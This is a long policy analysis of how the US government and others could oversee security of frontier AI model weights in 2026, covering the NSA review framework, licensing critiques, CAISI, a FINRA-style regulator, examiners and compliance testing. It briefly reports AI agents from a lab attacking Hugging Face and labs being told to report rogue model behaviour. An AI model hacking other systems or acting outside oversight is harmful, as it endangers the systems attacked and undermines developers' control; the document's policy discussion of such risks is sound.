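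The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could apply to someone who used an AI agent to steal a model from a lab, but the prosecution would come only after the theft, and a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to appear in an American court.

A model can also be worth stealing without being covered. The benchmark measures hacking, so it could miss a model that is mainly valuable for designing weapons or automating AI research. The access period is tied to a planned release, so it may never begin for a model a lab intends to use only internally. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, proposes requiring disclosure of any system that reaches the developer's state-of-the-art level under the benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The government would then learn about such a model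 earlier, but disclosure would not protect the weights.

### Access decisions in June and July

The government intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter that led the company to take two models offline worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

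Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it first released the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and says the federal government had vetted the partners. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad one.

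Officially, the White House does not license models, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order repeats that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. OpenAI's account refers to a request, which a company may in principle refuse. But Altman said that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible, which suggests he did not feel free to set the date himself.

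In both interventions, the government restricted who could use the models. Protecting the weights from theft was not the main aim, and a thief who had the weights could have ignored both restrictions. Any protection for the weights would have had to come from the developers' own security or from separate rules.

### The framework of August 2026

The Financial Times reported that officials were discussing voluntary release standards with companies by early July (summarised in Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 3 August, an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials went through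 it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. Together they could be broader than the order's test of hacking ability, or they could be a loose summary of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

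Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own. If she is right, the framework goes beyond the order and briefly restricts a lab's internal use of its best model.

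These measures would still cover only a small part of a model's life. Suppose a lab uses a finished model internally for 90 days, submits it for 30 and then sells access for 180. The special protection would last for 30 of the 300 days. Even during those 30 days, it would achieve little unless it covered every copy, because a thief could otherwise take the weights from the lab's ordinary servers.

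The framework excludes models with published weights and does not restrict them after release. Nolan points out that this seems to exempt the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The exemption probably matters little in their case, because those companies would be unlikely to submit a model to the NSA voluntarily, and the agency can download the published ones and test them itself. It matters more for an American developer that plans to publish a model, because the weights may be as valuable to a thief before release as those of a closed model.

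CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have followed by early December.

In the meantime, the administration reached a further agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September after a meeting with Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they promised internal controls to monitor their models and stop them from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called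 the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. As Duball describes them, the promises are mainly about how models behave. Better monitoring might also help a lab detect theft of model weights, but the pact sets no level of protection for them.

### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

Critics from both left and right say the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

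The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together the steps do. The government sets a standard, decides who may use a model early and tells the company when it can go ahead. OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline, so it had reason to treat a request as an order. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the other Conner article, so the two are not independent assessments.

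The legal limits on licensing protect only a company that is willing to sue. The order denies creating a licence, meaning a permission that companies legally need. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from a statute, which the order does not cite, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. But OpenAI complied, so no judge had to decide whether it could have refused. The government also has other ways to punish a company that refuses, as the export-control letter showed.

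"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June and July. It is harder to say whether it describes the routine since August, because the government publishes no record of which models it has reviewed or what it asked their developers to change. A developer might now submit every model willingly and have it reviewed within days, or officials might be holding some releases for weeks.

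An informal licence would give the government considerable power over security. Officials could tell a developer that they would be happier about a launch if the developer moved its model weights to an isolated network, and the developer might well agree. This could improve protection faster than any bill in Congress. But other developers would not know that the standard had changed, and later officials could drop it without telling anyone.

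### The case for putting these agencies in charge

Protecting model weights from a foreign state is mainly a counterintelligence problem, and national security agencies employ the country's counterintelligence specialists. These agencies can change their advice as soon as they learn of a new method of attack. A civilian regulator would have to ask them for the intelligence about it, wait for permission to use it and find staff with security clearances to read it.

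There are also good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If developers knew the questions in a hacking test, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing each lab's defences would be even worse, because it would help attackers. Security agencies are used to handling such material, and companies may be more open with them if the details will never be published.

Attack and defence also draw on much the same knowledge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. This shows that an intelligence agency can give open advice, though not that the arrangement works better than a separate agency would.

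### Secrecy and the lack of an appeal

A developer that thinks its model has been wrongly designated has no obvious way to challenge the decision. It may not see the test, the threshold or its own score. The order also states, as executive orders usually do, that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company could still sue under other laws if an agency used the designation against it, but it would be trying to prove an error in a test it had not seen.

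The NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. A test that was too easy to trigger would delay harmless models, while one that was too hard to trigger would let a dangerous model through with implied approval.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly grant early access to one political party but not the other, or hold back a model while letting a favoured competitor launch. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration has been trying in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic would therefore have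 reason to doubt the NSA's judgement of its models, even if that judgement were fair.

### The advantage to firms that have seen the rules

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

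A large lab that knows the procedure can prepare its documents and secure servers in advance and plan its launch around the review, while a smaller one would have to guess at what is required. Customers may also begin to prefer models they think the government has approved. Companies that publish their weights are unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and some fear losing customers to companies that can.

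The size of this advantage is uncertain. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, which would spare them the work and delay of a review. Some observers thought excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up. The harm would be greatest for a small lab whose next model was close to the frontier, because it might suddenly come under rules that its larger competitors had known about for months.

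### Defending systems and exploiting them

The NSA protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in widely used software endangers the systems it protects but also gives it a way into foreign ones, so the agency must choose whether to have the flaw fixed or keep it secret. It faces this choice more often if an AI model can find such flaws quickly.

The 30-day period worsens this conflict. During that time the NSA could have a powerful hacking model that most defenders did not. It could report every flaw the model found to the clearinghouse that the order created under the Treasury to coordinate repairs, or it could keep a few for its own operations, because the order does not require it to report them all. The order does call for "use" requirements on the government's access, which could forbid such operations, but any such rules are in the unpublished framework.

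The NSA has lost control of such secrets before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept for its own use. Weeks later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it. Giving an asset to an intelligence agency therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay secret.

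The security agencies are also potential customers of the labs. NSPM-11 directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An agency that urgently wanted a model might overlook a weakness in the developer's security, or use its review to get better terms. A developer that depended on defence contracts might find it hard to object.

Supporters of the NSA's role can reply that government has managed this conflict in other settings. In 2017 the White House published rules under which a committee of agencies, including civilian departments such as Commerce, decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. A similar committee could decide what happens to flaws that agencies find while reviewing AI models. This would be a useful check, but outsiders would still have to trust what the agencies told the committee. The December pause in cryptography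 research, which the NSA reportedly requested, shows that this trust can be lost quickly.

### Publishing the framework or writing it into law

The simplest reform would be to publish the procedure but keep the test questions secret. Developers would know which kinds of model are covered, what they must submit, how long officials have to answer and who decides. ARI argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies have read it. The nuclear regulator similarly publishes how many plants fail its mock attacks but withholds the details.

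The Federation of American Scientists also proposes separating the NSA's roles. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

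This would catch technical mistakes better than the current arrangement does. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the NSA. The proposal is modelled on the cloud scheme FedRAMP, whose delays would be a poor precedent for a 30-day review.

A statute could give developers rights that a published procedure would not. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to rule out an appeal. Lori Trahan, the Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to go further and move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

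A law could also require developers of covered models to protect their weights against attackers the NSA has identified, which the order does not do. The NSA could supply the intelligence and the attack teams, while someone else decided whether the developer had complied. Trump opposed federal AI legislation as of late September, according to Duball, so a statute may have to wait. The White House could publish the framework's unclassified parts without action by Congress.

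## Civilian regulators and industry bodies as overseers

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but only when their developers agree, and it cannot regulate them. Several proposals from 2026 would give CAISI or a similar body more authority, while others would leave much of the work to the industry.

### CAISI and the European AI Office

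The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security risks and American competitiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in 2026.

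Voluntary testing has been useful. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. But CAISI cannot make a lab hand over a model, search its servers or fine anyone. It also has far fewer staff than any lab it tests. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than a leading developer spends on training a single model.

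CAISI mostly tests what a model can do. Judging whether a spy could steal the model takes different skills, so it would need people who can inspect buildings, networks and hiring to oversee security.

The European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 with a planned staff of about 140, has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents, impose fines, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, which it can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.

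The AI Office's weakness is that it has no intelligence agency of its own. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the office depends on national intelligence services to tell it who is attacking the labs. US agencies may have the best information, since most frontier labs are American, but they have no duty to share it with the office.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at American labs. In the first, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department to set and enforce compulsory standards, including protection against foreign states. In the second, the General Services Administration would extend FedRAMP, its scheme for cloud services, and authorise developers that want to sell to federal agencies. In the third, an industry consortium would certify companies, which would join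 voluntarily but then have to follow its rules. The fourth involves cooperation on matters such as threat intelligence and staff vetting, with no compliance regime.

| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | New Commerce Department institute | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | General Services Administration | Medium | Medium | Medium |
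| Industry certification | Industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No single body | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has run any of the four schemes on AI labs. The first two columns also overlap. For example, federal authorisation loses marks on security because companies can opt out of it, and on compliance for much the same reason.

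The choice between the options depends heavily on how much weight a government gives to burden. RAND's researchers don't assign numbers to the ratings, but as an illustration, suppose low counts as 1, medium-low as 2, medium as 3 and high as 5, with the lightest burden scoring highest. Mandatory standards then score 11 out of 15, authorisation and certification 9 each, and voluntary cooperation 7. If burden counts double, certification comes first with 14 and the other three tie at 12. A government that cares mainly about innovation and one that cares mainly about theft could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same table.

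The "high" rating for security under mandatory standards looks optimistic. It reflects the regulator's authority to demand defences against states, but labs cannot buy the protected chips because no one sells them yet. The rating is more convincing as a comparison with voluntary schemes, since only a compulsory scheme would reach a lab that did not want to take part.

### An industry-funded regulator

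In July 2026, after the government had interfered with their releases, Anthropic and OpenAI complained that officials had gone too far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an alternative plan, in which an independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal the same week.

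Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Under the administration's plan, Wall Street firms and AI companies would both help to set safety standards. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts to review models, using tests developed with government agencies and the national laboratories. The industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised his idea. These rivals may have agreed because the design is sensible, or because they expected a lenient regulator.

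Neither plan, as Bloomberg described it, settled who could punish a company. FINRA's own arrangement is clearer. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, most of which need the SEC's approval, and can fine, suspend or expel members. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Compulsory membership would need a law. Congress gave the SEC authority over private associations of brokers in 1938, but no equivalent statute covers AI developers. If the president created the body without a statute, a lab could decline to join, and the scheme would resemble RAND's industry certification. Even with a statute, the government would have to supervise the body closely. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator might similarly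 need government approval before suspending a lab's work.

The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could threaten its budget by leaving. If five frontier labs funded an AI regulator equally, each would supply 20 percent of its budget. The labs would also employ most of the people qualified to work for the regulator, and an examiner who hoped for a job at one of them might hesitate to write a damaging report.

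FINRA's record gives some support to this worry. A 2009 review found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud. But the SEC, a government agency, missed repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, so making the overseer a public body does not guarantee better oversight.

An industry body can be strict when its members suffer for each other's mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and privately shows their chief executives how the results compare. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Since the Hugging Face attack, AI labs have had some of the same interest in preventing each other's mistakes. Peer pressure would do less to prevent theft by foreign states, though, because such a theft might never become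 public.

### OpenAI's blueprint and private audits

A month before the FINRA plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a larger role for government. CAISI would become the main federal institution for evaluating frontier models, and developers would have to submit to its tests before release. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had followed the safety rules, including their own published frameworks. Federal law would then replace state laws on the same risks.

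CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In a critique that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If five labs each released six models a year and every evaluation took one team four weeks, CAISI would need 120 team-weeks a year. Two teams working 48 weeks each could finish 24 of the 30 evaluations, and the other six models could be released untested.

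Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also objects that Congress can override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, leaving a period with no state laws and no working federal scheme. She adds that OpenAI would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures. A body that keeps revising its standards is open to influence from whichever company knows the most. OpenAI also left out the process federal agencies normally have to follow for binding rules, in which they publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons.

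Like California's law, the audits check a lab against its own framework, so an auditor has no basis for calling that framework inadequate. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

Anthropic gave a different answer in June, eight days after OpenAI, proposing a regime like aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The bill Anthropic drafted in October was much more cautious. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. A regulator might struggle to show that a quiet theft of weights met that threshold, because the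 damage would depend on what the thief did next.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders that set conditions for trusting private assurance. They asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, that audits be mandatory and independent, and that states remain free to go further. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

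An auditor's independence depends on who picks and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Congress set a precedent in accounting after the Enron scandal, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Public companies have to pay the board's fees, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, so no company can cut off the money after a bad report. The same arrangement would remove one of the main weaknesses of the FINRA plan.

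Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it would benefit from more generous terms, but OpenAI's blueprint raises the same concern. Under that plan, CAISI could find a serious fault and still be unable to stop the release.

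### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, goes further than any of the industry plans. The document lists no author or organisation, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. It argues that the government should treat frontier AI as it treats nuclear material and dangerous germs, by defining the hazard itself and sending its own people to check the safeguards.

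The first part is a common scale of AI hazard levels. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to set the levels and the safeguards for each one. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test it against real incidents.

It is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The lowest biosafety level covers microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and the highest, level 4, covers deadly agents such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed suits or cabinets. The organism a laboratory studies therefore determines the equipment it needs.

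A model is harder to place on such a scale than a pathogen like Ebola, because it can gain abilities from better prompting, new software or extra computing power after testers have graded it. The scale would also measure something different from RAND's security levels, which describe the attacker a defence should stop. Officials would have to connect the two, for example by deciding that any model able to help design a biological weapon needs SL4. That decision depends on cost and acceptable risk as much as on technical questions, and six months is not long to make it.

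The second part would station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether safeguards matched each model's risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would stay out of business decisions and content moderation. They would be well placed to notice problems that no outside test reveals, such as a researcher who keeps weights on the wrong server because the approved one is slow.

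In September, frontier companies committed to a similar arrangement, giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can send them away, but a statute could give federal examiners the right to stay.

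Examiners who work alongside the people they inspect can become too sympathetic to them. Bank regulators have this problem with staff stationed at large banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its examiners too deferential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. Rotation would be harder in AI, because there are few labs and a new examiner would need months to learn how each one works.

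The framework is weakest on penalties for noncompliance. Its penalties appear in a section on AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, where a company could face civil liability for harm if it knowingly concealed serious risks or misrepresented its systems. The document does not explain what would happen to a lab that ignored an examiner's warning about a commercial model. It also does not identify which agency would employ the examiners, and an intelligence agency would probably run the teams very differently from a civilian regulator.

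### Dividing the work

A government can split oversight between an agency that understands espionage and one that can make rules in public. Britain did this for telephone networks in 2021. Ofcom, the civilian communications regulator, enforces the security duties and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, supplies technical advice. Companies can challenge the regulator's decisions, and the regulator does not have to gather its own intelligence.

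Pieces of a similar American system already exist as separate proposals. On the civilian side, senators discussed in September letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her party's coming majority improves the framework's prospects.

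Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly, both on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill directing the NSA to look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issue guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage (ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*). *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, to help them detect threats. Participation would be voluntary. If Congress combined these ideas with the Senate draft, the NSA would advise labs and the commerce secretary would decide whether a lab had done enough.

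The Energy Department is another candidate, because it is civilian and already guards nuclear weapons secrets. A 2025 Senate bill would let it demand a developer's code, training data and weights, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of refusal (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). A security inspector needs far less access than that, and can check how a lab stores its weights without taking a copy.

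Companies could keep part of the oversight work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that developers test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and the government conduct mandatory tests of the most advanced ones before release. Governments would draw on industry's expertise but keep authority over the requirements. OpenAI has also moved towards compulsory rules since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control.

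### What the agencies would have to share

Khan notes that model evaluation needs clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency procedures that do not exist in usable form. She thinks passing intelligence on may prove harder than gathering it. The same gap would affect security rules.

If the NSA learned that a foreign service could defeat a particular device for limiting outgoing data, a few cleared officials at the regulator would need the full account to judge how urgent the danger was. The labs' engineers would need to know only which model to replace, what to replace it with and by when. But sharing even that much might reveal to the foreign service that the NSA had been listening, and the agency that collects intelligence normally controls who sees it. Without a duty to warn the regulator within a fixed time, the NSA could protect its source by saying nothing while labs went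 on using the device.

The regulator would have information that the NSA needs too. It would hold every lab's security plan and incident reports, so it could notice, for example, that three labs had seen the same odd login attempts. The NSA might recognise the attacker. Labs would want a legal guarantee that the NSA would use their network plans only for defence.

Attack tests would require a more awkward exchange between the NSA and the regulator. If an NSA team broke into a lab, it would have to tell the regulator how far it got and what the lab should fix. If the team failed, the regulator would need to know whether it had held back its best methods, and a report saying only that the lab passed would not reveal that.

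Labs would also have to be candid with both, which is difficult if every admission can lead to a fine. Aviation deals with this by separating the people who hear about mistakes from the people who punish them. Since 1976, pilots have reported unsafe events in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licences, funds the system and waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report. A lab could similarly tell an adviser about a near miss, such as finding a copy of the weights on the wrong server before anyone took it. Confidentiality should not extend to a theft, because the regulator would have to warn other labs and decide whether the victim could keep operating.

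## How compliance would be checked

Any overseer has to find out whether a developer's defences work, but usually knows less about them than the developer does. Mitch and colleagues describe a full sequence of checks for the first of their four options, a hypothetical mandatory regime they call SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI).

### A developer's path through SAFE-AI

Imagine a developer called Tarn that is training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the example used earlier to explain compute thresholds. Tarn first registers the model through a secure government portal, giving its type, its estimated training compute and where that compute comes from. The regulator then uses Tarn's own figure to place it in one of three tiers. A five-member board, which the president appoints and the Senate confirms, sets the thresholds. Mitch and colleagues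 offer these as an illustration:

| Tier | Training compute | Security required | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Baseline controls, plus a plan to withstand foreign states | Regular audits, break-in tests by government teams, continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A plan to meet the baseline controls | Yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10^23 FLOP | Baseline controls | Registration and self-certification |

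Tarn's tier depends on which training stages that first figure includes. If Tarn counts only pre-training, it falls in Tier 2 and never faces a government break-in test. If it must also count later training that makes up 20 percent of the total, it falls in Tier 1. The regulations would have to specify which stages count.

Tier 2, the middle tier, is very wide. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^23 FLOP in about three and a half hours, so the tier could include many companies far behind the frontier, each needing a yearly audit. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls could roughly match SL3, which is a lot to ask of a Tier 3 developer whose model those chips could train within a few hours.

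Suppose Tarn reports the higher figure and enters Tier 1. It looks for weaknesses in its computers, buildings, staffing and suppliers, then writes a security plan. The plan covers the baseline controls and explains how Tarn will achieve required results, such as preventing a sophisticated state from copying or altering the weights. The regulator reviews the plan, and inspectors visit to compare it with what Tarn does. They check the access controls, walk through the training process and interview engineers and executives as well as security staff.

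The checks continue after approval. Tarn must regularly scan its network for known flaws and report any serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It reports lesser incidents every quarter, along with figures such as how quickly it detects intrusions. Teams from the NSA or CISA periodically try to break in, and employees can report violations to the regulator in confidence. If a check reveals a fault, Tarn gets a list of corrections with deadlines and faces penalties if it ignores them.

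The required results correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, so a Tier 1 developer could pass every check without showing that it could stop a state's top-priority operation, the kind SL5 addresses.

### What each check can find

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Gaps the developer notices while completing the form | Lies and honest mistakes |
| Document audit | Missing rules and records that contradict each other | Practices that differ from the paperwork |
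| On-site inspection | Differences between the plan and what staff do | Anything the developer tidies up for the visit |
| Resident examiner | Shortcuts that have become routine | Flaws outside the examiner's expertise |
| Government break-in test | Working routes to the weights | Routes the team didn't try, and many attacks through people |
| Incident report | Intrusions the developer has detected | Thefts that nobody noticed |
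| Whistleblower | Concealment and false records | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to report |

Suppose Tarn's records list four copies of its weights, but an engineer left a fifth on a test server and forgot about it. Tarn would honestly certify that it has four, and a document audit would confirm that number because the auditor reads the same list. An inspector would find the fifth copy only by searching the servers. A resident examiner might hear an employee mention it, and a break-in team might steal it.

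Self-certification is useful because the government can prosecute a developer that signs a false statement. But where it was the only check, basic failures among defence suppliers and health care providers went undetected. State laws tend to use cheaper checks, such as the published frameworks and incident reports that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

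Incident reports can mislead even when they are truthful. If Tarn suffers ten intrusions, catches nine within two days and never notices the tenth, it will report an average detection time of two days at most. A lab with better detection might find all ten, one of them after six months, and look much worse. A regulator that treated a high count or a long delay as a bad mark would discourage labs from looking for intrusions. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Those reports will have the same limit, because a lab can report only the behaviour it catches.

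Break-in tests are weakest at checking defenses against attacks through people. A test team can send staff a fake email or try to talk its way past reception, but it cannot threaten an engineer's family and is unlikely to spend four years getting an agent hired. For coercion and planted staff, the regulator has to rely on vetting records, limits on access and colleagues who notice something odd.

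The checks are more useful together. If a CISA team spends months inside Tarn's network and Tarn's quarterly reports mention no intrusion, the regulator learns that Tarn's other reports are probably incomplete too. Regulators elsewhere also use cheap checks to decide where to carry out expensive ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, concentrates inspections on operators with repeated or serious events.

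Checking compliance is harder if the developer is trying to deceive its auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how far an audit depends on the company's word. They recommend the first level, which represents the best of current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from the proposal, but this gives them no reason to understate what auditors can already do.

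Until the higher levels exist, an audit of Tarn will be better at finding mistakes than fraud. Whistleblowers partly make up for this, because several people usually have to cooperate to hide a serious failure.

### What a clean test proves

A regulator would have to rely heavily on break-in tests to judge defences against a foreign intelligence service. Government teams can imitate a state attacker more closely than commercial teams can, and they can spend longer on each test. CISA once spent eight months simulating a sophisticated state's attack on a federal civilian agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two to three months.

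The government team's eight months of work is still a small effort compared with a real attack. If the team had ten people, it would have spent 80 person-months. The attacker RAND assumes for SL4 has 100 specialists for a year, or 1,200 person-months, which is 15 times as much. The SL5 attacker, with 1,000 specialists for three years, would have 450 times as much.

A simple calculation shows how much reassurance a clean result gives. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is an even chance that a state attacker has a route to a lab's weights, and that a test finds an existing route 60 percent of the time. Among 100 such labs, 50 have a route, and the test finds it at 30 of them. The other 20 pass, along with the 50 labs that have no route. Of the 70 labs with clean results, 20 are still vulnerable, or about 29 percent:

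P(route, given a clean test) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

A second, independent test would find the route at 12 of those 20 labs. That would leave 8 vulnerable labs among the 58 with clean results, or about 14 percent. A third test would lower the figure to about 6 percent.

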